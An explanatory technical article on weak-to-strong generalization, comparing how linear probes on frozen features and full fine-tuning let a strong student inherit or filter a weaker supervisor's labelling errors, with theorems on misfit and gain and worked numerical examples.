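# Linear probing versus full fine-tuning when a strong model learns from weak labels

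## Two ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels

In weak-to-strong generalization, a more capable model (the strong student) learns a task from the answers of a less capable one (the weak supervisor). Researchers want to know whether the student can become better at the task than the supervisor. The student starts with an advantage because pretraining (the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text) gave it knowledge that the supervisor lacks.

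Linear probing trains the student on the supervisor's answers by fitting a small linear classifier on the student's internal activations, leaving the pretrained network unchanged. Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the network. The choice matters because some of the supervisor's answers are wrong, and a student with more trainable weights has more capacity to learn those mistakes.

### Why a small model stands in for a human

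The problem comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Developers steer current language models largely through human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and training reinforces the behaviour they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), describes a future model that writes a million lines of very complicated code, which no reviewer can reliably judge for safety or for whether it follows the user's instructions. In its own summary of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI calls humans in that position "weak supervisors". *Trust Functions* (2026), a paper on filtering a weak teacher's labels, starts from the observation that language models already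 surpass human performance on some complex tasks.

In 2023 nobody could directly study humans supervising a broadly superhuman model, since no such model existed. Even with one, experimenters would have no way to score its answers on tasks where humans cannot judge them. Burns and colleagues therefore used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superhuman one, on a task with known correct answers. They hid those answers from the large model, the student, and used them afterwards to measure how well it did. An experiment takes little time because it can use any pair of models and any labelled task, and it needs no human raters.

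Burns and colleagues point out two ways their experiment differs from humans supervising stronger future models. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what humans say, errors included, whereas today's large models have had little reason to learn how a particular small model goes wrong. Copying the supervisor may therefore be easier to avoid in the experiment than with human supervisors. This matters for linear probes because a probe can pick up a supervisor's error only if the student's activations already encode it in a usable form, and a model that represents human error in detail would encode many more such errors. Second, people wrote the pretraining data, so the large model has already seen human-level answers to many of the test tasks, and abilities beyond the human level may be harder to draw out.

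Researchers still use this set-up. In April 2026 the newsletter Import AI (2026) covered a study in which Anthropic gave the problem to AI agents to test automated research. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the teacher is a chat model with 0.5 billion weights and the student is a base model with 4 billion.

### The procedure of December 2023

Burns and colleagues applied the procedure to language classification, to chess puzzles, and to the human comparison data behind ChatGPT's reward model (the model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer). The classification version is the simplest to follow. It takes 22 public datasets and turns each into yes-or-no questions. A multiple-choice science question, for instance, becomes several pairs of a question and one candidate answer, with the label 1 where the answer is right and 0 where it is wrong. The authors balanced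 the two classes, so that guessing scores 50%. From there the steps are these:

1. Split the dataset into two halves, and keep related items, such as several pairs from one question, in the same half.
2. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on the first half with the correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
3. Run the supervisor on the second half and record its predictions. These are the weak labels.
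4. Train a large pretrained model on the second half with the weak labels in place of the correct ones. This is the strong student.
5. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do on the task when nobody misleads it.
6. Score the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model against correct labels on a separate test set.

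The split in step 1 ensures that the supervisor labels only examples it wasn't trained on. On its own training examples, it would partly reproduce the correct labels it had learned, making the weak labels more accurate than those it would produce on new examples. Correct labels would leak in the same way if items from one question appeared in both halves.

In the classification tasks, the student trains for up to two epochs (passes through the data), and the stopping point is chosen by accuracy on a held-out validation set with weak labels. Using the correct labels to choose it would be cheating, because nobody has them in the situation the experiment imitates. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the procedure on openly available models, accordingly lists four portions of data: one with correct labels for the supervisor, one with weak labels for the student, a validation portion with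 weak labels, and a test portion with correct labels.

A weak label can be soft, meaning the supervisor's probability for each class, or hard, meaning only the class it ranks first. If the supervisor gives an answer a 0.55 probability of being right, the soft label is 0.55 and the hard label is 1. The hard label would also be 1 if the probability were 0.99, so it doesn't show the student how confident the supervisor was. Burns and colleagues used soft labels for the classification tasks and reward modelling, but for chess they used the supervisor's single most likely move.

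With two classes, the usual training loss on one example is the cross-entropy, −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), where the weak label q is the supervisor's probability for class 1 and p is the student's. For any given q, this is smallest when p = q, so the student minimizes the training loss by reproducing the supervisor's probability on every example, including the ones the supervisor gets wrong.

### Scoring the student

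The standard score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (strong ceiling − supervisor)

All three quantities are scores against correct labels, usually accuracies. For example, if the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the ceiling model 80% and the student 72%, the student has closed 12 of the 20 percentage points between supervisor and ceiling, so its PGR is 12/20 = 0.6. PGR is 1 if the student matches the ceiling, 0 if it only matches the supervisor, and negative if it does worse than the supervisor. When the supervisor and ceiling are almost equal, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio means little. EleutherAI left four datasets out of its comparisons because all its models were close to perfect on them.

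PGR measures how much better the student is than its supervisor, but not how many of the supervisor's mistakes the student learned. Error agreement measures this as the share of the supervisor's wrong answers that the student repeats on held-out examples. Burns and colleagues measure how often student and supervisor agree over the whole test set, then separately on the inputs the supervisor gets right and on those it gets wrong, where the agreement rate is error agreement.

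Two students can have the same PGR but different error agreement, so judging whether a training method limits copying requires both scores. To continue the invented example, suppose the supervisor gets 600 of 1,000 yes-or-no test questions right and 400 wrong. One student keeps 540 of the right answers and corrects 180 of the wrong ones, for a total of 720 and a PGR of 0.6. It repeats the other 220 errors, so its error agreement is 55%. Another student keeps 580 right answers and corrects 140 wrong ones, which gives the same total and PGR, but it repeats 260 errors, or 65%. The first student copies fewer errors but makes 60 new mistakes, compared with 20 for the second.

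### What a probe trains and what fine-tuning trains

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer updates these vectors by combining information from different positions in the text. After the last layer, each position has a vector whose length is the model's hidden width. In ordinary use, a final linear layer called the unembedding turns that vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses the scores to predict the next token. Here, "features" and "representation" both mean the vector that the unembedding takes as input. Pretraining has shaped this vector, which summarizes what the network has extracted from the text.

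For classification, Burns and colleagues replace the unembedding with a two-output linear layer, called the "head". They initialize its weights with the rows of the old unembedding for the tokens "0" and "1".

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, give a compact notation for the two training methods. Write g_B(x) for the features that a network with weights B computes from an input x, and v for the weights of the head. The prediction is then

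f(x) = v · g_B(x),

the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight in v. Pretraining supplies the starting weights B₀. Linear probing holds B at B₀ and chooses v to minimize the loss on the training labels. Full fine-tuning starts from the same B₀ but changes v and B together by gradient descent: it repeatedly computes how the loss responds to each weight and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The features themselves change along the way. Such training can adapt them to the task, and it can also damage them.

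A linear probe trains far fewer weights than full fine-tuning. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its Llama 3 family, gives the 8-billion-weight version a hidden width of 4,096. A linear probe with two outputs on this model trains only 2 × 4,096 = 8,192 weights, plus one or two constant terms. With two classes, only the difference between the outputs affects the probabilities, so the probe effectively has 4,096 weights.

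Full fine-tuning changes all of the model's 8 billion weights except those in the unembedding, which the head replaces. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), a pretraining study that uses a model of the same dimensions, reports a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and keeps the unembedding separate from the input layer. The unembedding therefore holds 128,256 × 4,096, or about 525 million, weights. Subtracting these, which neither paper does, leaves about 7.5 billion weights, roughly 900,000 for each one in the probe.

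Probing also takes much less compute than fine-tuning. A probe leaves the network unchanged, so an experimenter can compute the features of every example once, store them, and then fit the head in a separate, much smaller calculation. Burns and colleagues trained their probes for 200 epochs, compared with two for fine-tuning on the classification tasks, and still recommend probing as the quicker way to try out ideas.

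*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024) offers a way to see both methods as fitting a linear function to the weak labels. A probe is linear in the network's activations. A fine-tuned model is also approximately linear as long as its weights stay near their starting values, but it uses a far larger set of features, one for each weight. Each feature measures how much the output changes when that weight changes. Freezing the network reduces the number of features from billions to a few thousand.

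Some published experiments use variants of linear probing and full fine-tuning. EleutherAI trains its student models with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Its probes use activations from layer 16 of 32 instead of the last layer.

### Why a perfect fit is a failure

If the student learns the weak labels so well that it gives the supervisor's answer on every test question, its accuracy equals the supervisor's and the PGR is zero. Burns and colleagues expect this result from naive training on unlimited data. EleutherAI concludes that weak-to-strong generalization requires a student that is not too good at lowering its training loss.

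A "perfect fit" here means that the student agrees with the supervisor on new inputs. Memorizing individual labels does less harm than learning the rule that produced the errors, because a student can match every weak label in its training set and still differ from the supervisor elsewhere. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* proves, for linear models under particular assumptions, that such a student can generalize well even when the weak labels look almost like random guesses.

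In practice, strong students usually beat their supervisors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) still calls this counterintuitive, because the training objective only rewards matching the supervisor's labels. Something must keep the students from matching them completely. EleutherAI compares the effect of pretraining to a prior belief in statistics. In this account, the weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rule than for the truth, but pretraining has already inclined the student towards the truth. Training on a limited number of examples and stopping early help preserve that inclination.

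Freezing the features is a stricter limit. The argument from unlimited data assumes that the student can express the supervisor's rule, but a probe can express only weighted sums of the frozen features. If no weighted sum reproduces the supervisor's errors, more weak labels will not teach the probe to reproduce them, whereas a fully fine-tuned student can change its features until some weighted sum does. Burns and colleagues do not spell this step out, but it follows from the definitions.

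The same limit can keep a probe from learning the correct answers. Suppose a network has just two features, each either +1 or −1, and the correct answer is "yes" when they have the same sign. The features determine the answer, but no weighted sum with a cut-off gets more than three of the four combinations right. A network with 4,096 features may well have one that already records whether the signs match, which would let the probe succeed, but this depends on the task and the pretraining. Burns and colleagues offer the hopeful view that the supervisor only has to bring out what the student already knows. They add that if a weighted sum of the features came close to the best solution, finding a good training method would become much simpler.

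When the features do fall short, they also lower the strong ceiling, because a probe trained on correct labels has the same limit. PGR can therefore be misleading when used to compare the two methods. For example, if the invented supervisor is still 60% accurate, fine-tuning might reach 72% under a ceiling of 80%, while a probe reaches 69% under its own ceiling of 75%. Both methods would have a PGR of 0.6, but the probe would get three more questions in every hundred wrong.

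## Which supervisor errors pass through frozen features

A probe on frozen features often reproduces part of a supervisor's error and misses the rest. The size of each part can be calculated exactly in the idealized case where the probe trains on unlimited data with squared loss. Training then minimizes the average squared difference between the probe's predictions and the weak labels over all possible inputs.

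### The probe as a projection

The correct answer is a function f(x) of the input x, for instance +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". The supervisor's label is g = f + e, where e(x) is its error on that input. The inner product ⟨h, k⟩ is the average of h(x)k(x) over all inputs, and two functions are orthogonal if ⟨h, k⟩ = 0. Similarly, ‖h‖² is the average of h(x)², so the supervisor's risk, its mean squared error against the correct answers, is ‖e‖².

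Let S be the set of functions the probe can express, which is all weighted sums of the frozen features. Training picks the function s in S with the smallest ‖g − s‖². To see what this implies, add to s a small multiple t of any other function h in S. The loss becomes

‖g − s − th‖² = ‖g − s‖² − 2t⟨g − s, h⟩ + t²‖h‖².

If ⟨g − s, h⟩ were not zero, a small t of the same sign would lower the loss, so s would not be the best fit. The remainder g − s is therefore orthogonal to every function in S, which makes s the orthogonal projection of the weak labels onto S. P denotes this projection, and Q = I − P gives the part it leaves out.

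The projection of a sum is the sum of the projections, so the trained probe is Pg = Pf + Pe. It misses the truth by f − Pg = Qf − Pe. The two pieces are orthogonal, so their squares add:

probe's risk = ‖Qf‖² + ‖Pe‖².

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, derive this identity as a special case of a formula for any student whose predictions depend linearly on its labels. The first term is the part of the truth that the features cannot express. It is also the risk of the probe's strong ceiling, since a probe trained on correct labels ends at Pf. The second term is the part of the supervisor's error that passes through the features. The supervisor's own risk splits into ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖², and subtracting the probe's risk from it leaves

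gain over the supervisor = ‖Qe‖² − ‖Qf‖².

The probe therefore can't learn the supervisor's errors outside S, which helps its accuracy, though it also can't learn the truth there. But if a supervisor overrates long answers and the student's features encode length, the probe learns to overrate long answers too, no matter how much data it is trained on.

### A worked example

As an invented example, let a, b and c be functions of the input that take the values +1 and −1 like independent fair coin flips. The probe can express a and b but not c, and the supervisor's error is 0.3b + 0.4c. Each function has an average square of 1 and any two are orthogonal, so the supervisor's risk is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25.

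Suppose first that the truth is a. The weak labels are a + 0.3b + 0.4c. The probe drops the 0.4c term and learns a + 0.3b, so its risk is 0.3² = 0.09, well below the supervisor's.

Now suppose the truth is a + 0.5c. The weak labels are a + 0.3b + 0.9c, and the probe again learns a + 0.3b. Dropping the c term removes the supervisor's 0.4c error but also the true 0.5c, so the probe's risk is 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34, worse than the supervisor's 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25.

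A larger student that can also express c and fits the weak labels fully reproduces the supervisor exactly, so its risk is 0.25 in both cases.

| Mean squared error | Truth is a | Truth is a + 0.5c |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Probe on weak labels | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Probe on correct labels | 0 | 0.25 |
| Larger student on weak labels | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The probe and the larger student differ only in direction c, so their comparison depends only on c. The supervisor's error there contributes 0.4² = 0.16 to the risk. Leaving c out therefore lowers the risk by 0.16 if the truth has nothing in that direction, but raises it by 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09 if the truth contributes 0.5² = 0.25. More generally, if two students both project, one onto a larger set of directions than the other, the smaller set gives the lower risk exactly when the supervisor's error is larger than the truth in the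 directions it lacks.

In the second case, the probe's ceiling equals the supervisor's risk, 0.25, so a PGR computed from squared errors would have a zero denominator, even though the probe has plainly done harm.

### The misfit theorem

In practice nobody can compute Qe or Qf without knowing the truth. An experimenter can, however, measure the misfit, the average squared difference between the trained student and the weak labels. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a theorem that links the two:

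student's risk ≤ supervisor's risk − misfit.

The student improves on its supervisor by at least its misfit to the supervisor's labels. In the projection notation, the misfit is ‖Qg‖² = ‖Qf + Qe‖². If the features can express the truth, Qf is zero, so the gain exactly equals the misfit, and both are ‖Qe‖².

The theorem makes no assumption about how the supervisor produced its labels, but it does place conditions on the student. The set of functions the student chooses from must contain the true function and must be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. The linear functions of a frozen representation form a convex set, so a linear probe meets both conditions if the true function is linear in its features. The student must also find the best fit over the whole input distribution.

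The proof resembles the argument for the projection. Moving a small fraction t of the way from the trained student towards the truth gives a new function. This function is still in the set because the set is convex, so it cannot fit the weak labels better than the student does. If A is the student's risk and X is the average of (truth − student) × (student − supervisor), then t²A + 2tX ≥ 0. Dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero gives X ≥ 0. The supervisor's risk equals A plus the misfit plus 2X, so it is at least A plus the misfit.

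A second theorem in the same paper relaxes the assumptions. If the best student in the set has a small risk ε, and training uses n examples with bounded labels, the inequality holds up to one error term of order √ε and others that shrink as n^(−1/4). The invented truth a + 0.5c has ε = 0.25, which is too large for the relaxed bound to guarantee anything.

Charikar and colleagues tested the prediction in 2024 with frozen features and linear heads. In the synthetic tests, a randomly initialized network supplied the true features. The researchers pretrained a two-layer network as the weak model and an eight-layer network as the strong one, then ran weak-to-strong training on 100 new regression tasks. The gain was almost equal to the misfit. They repeated the experiment on three molecular-property datasets (ESOL, FreeSolv and Lipop), with the molecular language model MolBERT as the student and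 much smaller transformers as supervisors, and the misfit again tracked the gain closely.

They also proposed choosing among students trained by different supervisors by picking the one with the smallest value of supervisor's error minus misfit. On Lipop, this rule chose the student with the lowest true error, 1.07, which is still above the exact inequality's limit of 0.90. The other seven students also exceed their own limits, by roughly 0.04 to 0.16, so the error terms of the relaxed theorem matter on real data. The rule also requires some correct labels to calculate the supervisor's error.

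A large misfit indicates a large gain only if the student's features suit the task. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the better model supervised the worse one, the misfit instead measured how much accuracy the student lost. The formulas give the same result. With an almost perfect supervisor, e is close to zero, so the misfit is about ‖Qf‖² and the gain is about −‖Qf‖². The same reversal happened without a deliberate swap when there was little pretraining data (five tasks of 250 examples instead of ten tasks of 2,000), because the two-layer network then learned better features than the eight-layer one.

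### From squared loss to classification

Language-model classifiers usually train on cross-entropy. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the theorem to a family of losses called Bregman divergences. These share with squared distance the property that the proof depends on, a version of Pythagoras' theorem for convex sets. The family includes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two classes is

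D(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

where p and q are two probabilities for class 1. It differs from cross-entropy only by a term that depends on p alone.

KL divergence is not symmetric. Standard training on soft labels minimizes D(supervisor‖student), but the theorem requires the reverse, D(student‖supervisor). If the supervisor gives an input a probability of 0.5 and the student gives it 0.9, the standard divergence is 0.51 and the reverse is 0.37. Swapping the two probabilities swaps these values. Reverse KL therefore penalizes the student less for being confident when the supervisor is unsure, and more for being unsure when the supervisor is confident.

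If the student is trained with reverse KL and its model class is convex and contains the truth, then its cross-entropy against the truth is lower than the supervisor's by at least D(student‖supervisor), averaged over inputs. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) independently proved a matching guarantee in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* and presented it as a result about training only the last linear layer. They also give a version for n examples, with error terms of order √ε and 1/√n.

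An ordinary classification probe does not meet the convexity condition, though. Yao and colleagues argue that the class of all linear functions meets it, but a classifier must output probabilities, so it passes its linear score through a sigmoid (or a softmax for several classes). Mulgund and Pabbaraju point out that the resulting class is not convex. Averaging two sigmoid curves that rise at different places gives a curve with two steps, which no single sigmoid can match. The reverse-KL guarantee for last-layer training therefore applies to a somewhat different model from the probe that experimenters usually fit.

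Mulgund and Pabbaraju fix this by training a weighted average of k sigmoid probes on the same frozen features. The guarantee then holds up to an error of order 1/√k, or √(c/k) with c classes, provided regularization keeps the probabilities away from 0 and 1. Optimization is harder, however, because gradient descent on the reverse objective can get stuck in a poor solution, whereas standard cross-entropy is convex when only a linear head is trainable.

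They tested the recipe with k = 100 on four yes-or-no language datasets, with the smallest GPT-2 model as supervisor and three larger GPT-2 models as students. Every student had a lower test loss than its supervisor, and larger students had both a larger misfit and a lower loss. Misfit was therefore a guide to which student improved more, but it was consistently larger than the gain, which the exact theorem rules out. They attribute much of this discrepancy to the theorem's assumption that the student can express the truth, since even students trained on correct labels kept a substantial test loss. When they scored everything against the best strong model's predictions instead of the correct labels, misfit and gain came much closer together. This result supports their explanation, but the check replaces the real task with one the student can express by construction.

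### Predicting the inherited error from two sets of features

The projection formula takes the supervisor's error as given. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ask where that error comes from. In their model the supervisor is itself a linear head on frozen features, trained on correct labels. Write P_w for the projection onto what the supervisor's features can express and P_s for the same projection with the student's features. The supervisor learns P_w f and misses (I − P_w)f. The student then picks up whatever part of that omission its own features can express. The squared difference between the student and its strong ceiling is therefore about

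‖P_s(I − P_w)f‖².

This is ‖Pe‖² again, written in terms of the two models' features. The full theorem covers finite samples and regularization, which soften the projections. It includes only the parts of the features that a sample of the given size represents reliably.

In a toy case from the paper, the correct answer y is a random number with variance 1, and the student's main feature is y itself. The supervisor's main feature mixes y with an unrelated noise variable ζ, also of variance 1, so that 60% of the feature's variance comes from y. The supervisor's best prediction is about 0.6y + 0.49ζ. It shrinks the answer by 0.4y, which adds 0.16 to its risk, and includes noise, which adds 0.24, for a total risk of 0.4. The student's main feature can express y but not ζ, so the student inherits the shrinkage but not the noise, and its risk is 0.16. In the paper, the student also has many minor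 features, which let it fit the weak labels almost perfectly on the training set while its risk on new inputs is still 0.16.

A supervisor of this kind always passes on some error to a student that can express the truth, and a short calculation, separate from the paper, gives the minimum. The supervisor misses part of the truth f, so its error e is correlated with f, and their average product is −‖e‖². Projecting e onto a set that contains f leaves this product unchanged, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives ‖Pe‖² ≥ ‖e‖⁴/‖f‖². When ‖f‖² is 1, the student's risk is at least the square of the supervisor's risk. The toy student reaches this minimum, with a risk of 0.16 against the supervisor's 0.4.

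The formula still contains f. To remove it, Xue and colleagues use the operator norm of P_s(I − P_w), which is the largest factor by which this product can stretch any set of labels. Computing it takes only the two models' features on unlabelled inputs. They then checked whether it predicts the student's error in three experiments, each with one student and many supervisors:

- 150 small transformers supervised MolBERT on the three molecular datasets, with only a linear head trained.
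- 22 text-embedding models supervised a stronger one, NV-Embed-v2, on two datasets of moral judgements, again with only a linear head trained.
- 28 smaller language models supervised Qwen-7B on science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension, with every weight of the student trained.

The feature-based number correlated strongly with the student's error in all three experiments. Among the smaller supervisors in the third, it remained a good predictor of that error, while model size was a poor one.

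The third result is the surprising one, because full fine-tuning changes the student's features and the derivation assumes they stay fixed. For this result, the researchers used activations from all layers of the pretrained models, which they call a simple heuristic, because last-layer features worked less well. The evidence suggests that pretrained features still affect which errors a fully fine-tuned student picks up. But each experiment compares supervisors for one student and one training method, so none measures whether freezing the features would have reduced the copying.

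### Why the most accurate supervisor may not be the best one

If the student's features filter errors, a supervisor's own accuracy is the wrong basis for choosing it. In the earlier invented example, the probe can express a and b, and the truth is a. Suppose one supervisor has error 0.3b + 0.4c, for a risk of 0.25, and another has error 0.4b, for a risk of 0.16. A probe trained on the first supervisor's labels has a risk of 0.09 because it can't express c, while a probe trained on the second's has a risk of 0.16 because it reproduces that supervisor's whole error.

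Li and Cai develop this for a student that learns from a weighted mixture of several supervisors' labels. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two situations, but the student's risk is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The only difference is whether the large error lies outside the functions the student can express. They also prove that weights chosen to minimize the supervisors' combined error can be arbitrarily worse, relative to the best achievable excess risk, than weights chosen for the student.

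No amount of unlabelled data can show which supervisor is better for the student. For example, the weak labels might be a + 0.3b + 0.9c. If the truth is a, the supervisor's risk is 0.9 and the probe's is 0.81 lower. If the truth is a + 0.5c, the same labels produce the same probe, but its risk is 0.09 higher than the supervisor's. The misfit is 0.81 in both cases. Li and Cai give a similar pair of cases and prove that, without correct labels, any procedure for telling whether the student has improved is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

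The missing information is small, however. Write s for the trained probe and q = g − s for the part of the weak labels it did not absorb. By their formula the gain is

‖g‖² − ‖s‖² − 2⟨f, q⟩.

Anyone with the two models can compute the first two terms. The last is ⟨f, q⟩, the average product of the correct answer and the rejected part of the labels, which you can estimate from a sample of correct labels. The gain equals the misfit if the correct answer is unrelated to the rejected part. A strong relationship between them means the probe has rejected some of the correct answer. In the example, ⟨f, q⟩ is 0 in the first case and 0.45 in the second, which gives gains of 0.81 and −0.09.

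### Why full fine-tuning falls outside these results

The projection argument relies on fixed features. In full fine-tuning, the features change with the labels, so no single projection P acts separately on the truth f and the error e. Doubling the supervisor's error need not double its effect on the student, and what the student learns from f + e is not the sum of what it would learn from f and from e. Li and Cai therefore exclude nonlinear fine-tuning from their results.

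Convexity also fails, because the average of two networks' outputs is usually not the output of any single network of the same size. In a deliberately crude example, the truth is a, and a student can learn a multiple of a or a multiple of c, but no combination of the two. If the supervisor's error is 0.4c, the student's best fit to the labels a + 0.4c is a, which is exactly right. If the error grows to 1.2c, the best fit is 1.2c, which is all error. The student's risk is then 1 + 1.44 = 2.44, against the supervisor's 1.44. The gain is −1, even though the student could express the truth and the misfit is 1.

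A fully fine-tuned network may also be flexible enough to express the supervisor's function. In that case, the best fit has zero misfit and zero gain, so the misfit guarantee holds trivially. The guarantee does not apply to a student that stops training before reaching the best fit.

The projection formula also applies to a fine-tuned network, with a larger S, as long as the network stays approximately linear in its weights. Enlarging S can only lower ‖Qf‖² and raise ‖Pe‖², so in this regime fine-tuning misses less of the truth and passes on more of the supervisor's error. Yao and colleagues show that for any student, however it is trained, the difference in loss between student and supervisor is at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. A fine-tuned student that closely agrees with its supervisor on new inputs therefore cannot be much better than the supervisor.

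### Lower squared error and higher accuracy

All these guarantees concern a loss, while most weak-to-strong experiments report accuracy. A classifier's answer depends only on which side of a threshold its prediction falls, so a prediction can move closer to the truth without changing the answer. In the worked example with truth a, the supervisor's label a + 0.3b + 0.4c always has the same sign as a, because the error never exceeds 0.7. The supervisor is therefore already 100% accurate, and the probe cuts the squared error from 0.25 to 0.09 without improving accuracy.

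Accuracy can even fall while squared error improves. If the truth is still a, the probe is unchanged, and the weak label is 0.4a + 0.5b + 0.2c, the supervisor's squared error is 0.6² + 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.65. The supervisor gives the right sign whenever a and b agree, and in half the cases where they disagree, because the term in c then gives the sum the right sign. Its accuracy is therefore 75%. The probe drops the term in c and learns 0.4a + 0.5b. Its squared error is slightly lower, at 0.61, but it is wrong every time a and b disagree, so its accuracy is 50%. It also repeats every one of the supervisor's wrong answers, for an error agreement of 100%.

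Mulgund and Pabbaraju state that their theorems do not guarantee anything about accuracy. In their GPT-2 experiments, the loss fell on all four datasets as the students got larger, and they report that accuracy held steady or rose on three.

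## When a probe can still fit the wrong labels

A probe trained on a few thousand examples can match every weak label in its training set, including the wrong ones, even when the errors lie outside its frozen features. It could not reproduce those errors if it had unlimited data.

Suppose the student has d features and a probe trains on N weak labels. Let X be the N × d matrix of the training examples' features, and y the vector of their labels. A probe with weights w matches every label, which statisticians call interpolation, if Xw = y. This is a system of N equations in d unknowns. If N is at most d and no example's feature vector is a weighted sum of the others, the system has a solution for any labels. A probe on a model with a hidden width of 4,096 can therefore match any labels on 2,000 such examples. If the supervisor got 800 of those labels wrong, the probe can repeat all 800 errors.

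### What decides accuracy on new inputs

When N is smaller than d, infinitely many weight vectors match the training labels, and they disagree on new inputs. Gradient descent on squared loss, started from zero, ends at the one with the smallest length, which *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* writes as

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

This solution's predictions on new inputs depend on the spectrum of the features, meaning how much the features vary along each principal direction. A small weight on a high-variance direction is enough to change a prediction, so the shortest solution relies mostly on such directions. If every direction had the same variance, 2,000 examples would determine the probe's weights along only 2,000 of 4,096 directions. The probe would match all its training labels but fail to reproduce about half of the supervisor's function on new inputs, including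 both what the supervisor gets right and what it gets wrong.

Two common settings make the preference for high-variance directions stronger. A ridge penalty adds λ‖w‖² to the average squared loss. Early stopping ends gradient descent before it converges. With plenty of data, a component of the weak labels along a direction with variance ψ is multiplied by

- ψ/(ψ + λ) under a ridge penalty,
- 1 − e^(−ψt) after training for time t.

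Both factors are close to 1 when ψ is large and close to 0 when it is small.

An invented example shows the effect. As in the earlier worked example, the truth is a and the weak labels are a + 0.3b + 0.4c, but the student can now express a, b and c. The student's features have variance 1 along a, 0.1 along b and 0.01 along c.

| Training time t | Error against the truth | Error against the weak labels |
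|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| unlimited | 0.25 | 0 |

At t = 5 the student has learned almost all of a, some of the error in b and hardly any of the error in c. If it trains to convergence, it matches its supervisor, errors included. If we swap the variances of a and c, stopping at t = 5 gives an error of 1.08, which is worse than always predicting zero. Early stopping helps only when the truth lies in directions with higher variance than the directions containing the supervisor's errors.

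### Matching every weak label without imitating the supervisor

*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai) studies a student that fits its weak labels exactly. The supervisor trains on n correct labels and then produces N = n^u hard labels for the student, with u greater than 1. Each model uses the smallest weight vector that matches its training labels. The student has d = n^p Gaussian features, far more than it has examples. A small group of n^r "favoured" features has a higher variance than the rest, and together they hold a share n^(−q) of the total variance. The correct answer is the sign of one favoured feature. The supervisor sees a subset of the student's features, with its own exponents q_w and r_w, so the student can express any rule the supervisor learns.

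As n grows, the student's accuracy approaches 100% if

u > q_w + r_w − min{1 − r, p + 1 − 2(q + r)}

and approaches 50% if u is below that threshold. This can happen even when the supervisor's own accuracy approaches 50%.

If n = 100, p = 3, q = 0.9 and r = 0.5, the student has a million features, and each of its 10 favoured ones has about 1,600 times the variance of an ordinary one. In this example, the supervisor has 10,000 features, and each of its 10 favoured ones has only four times the ordinary variance (q_w = 1.2, r_w = 0.5). The threshold is u = 1.2, or about 250 weak labels. These figures are only illustrative because the theorem concerns the limit of large n.

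The student succeeds because its score on a new input has the form αx + βg, where x is the feature that determines the correct answer and g is independent noise. Its accuracy is ½ + arctan(α/β)/π, which is about 90% when α is three times β. The supervisor's mistakes depend on thousands of low-variance features, and the student's shortest solution gives each of them little influence. The labels correlate only weakly with x, but x has high variance, so the effect of this correlation accumulates as labels are added.

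A probe can therefore match all its weak labels without learning the supervisor's rule. But the theorem requires far more features than examples, and 4,096 features is only about twice 2,000 examples. It also requires the truth to line up with a single high-variance direction, which Wu and Sahai say is rare in practice. They expect the student to imitate the supervisor when weak labels far outnumber features. Even with more features than examples, they expect imitation if the direction the supervisor learned has intermediate variance among the student's features.

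### Noise that averages out and noise that does not

In *Discrepancies are Virtue*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate how much of the error a supervisor picked up from random noise in its own training labels disappears as weak labels are added. Both models are linear probes on pretrained features, and each set of features lies in a subspace much smaller than its nominal width. The dimension of that subspace is the intrinsic dimension, d_s for the student and d_w for the supervisor. The overlap k between the two subspaces is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between them, so it is 0 when they are orthogonal and d_w when the student's subspace contains the supervisor's.

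With Gaussian features, noise of variance σ² and n training labels for the supervisor, the part of each model's error that comes from noise is

supervisor: σ²d_w / (n − d_w − 1)

student: σ²[k + (d_s/N)(d_w − k)] / (n − d_w − 1).

The student keeps the noise in the k shared dimensions however many weak labels it is trained on. Outside those dimensions, the supervisor's mistakes act like independent label noise, and their effect shrinks in proportion to d_s/N. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with the task of recognizing a car's brand. If the supervisor uses the design of the bodywork and the student uses the logo, the supervisor's mistakes have little to do with the logo, so the student averages them out.

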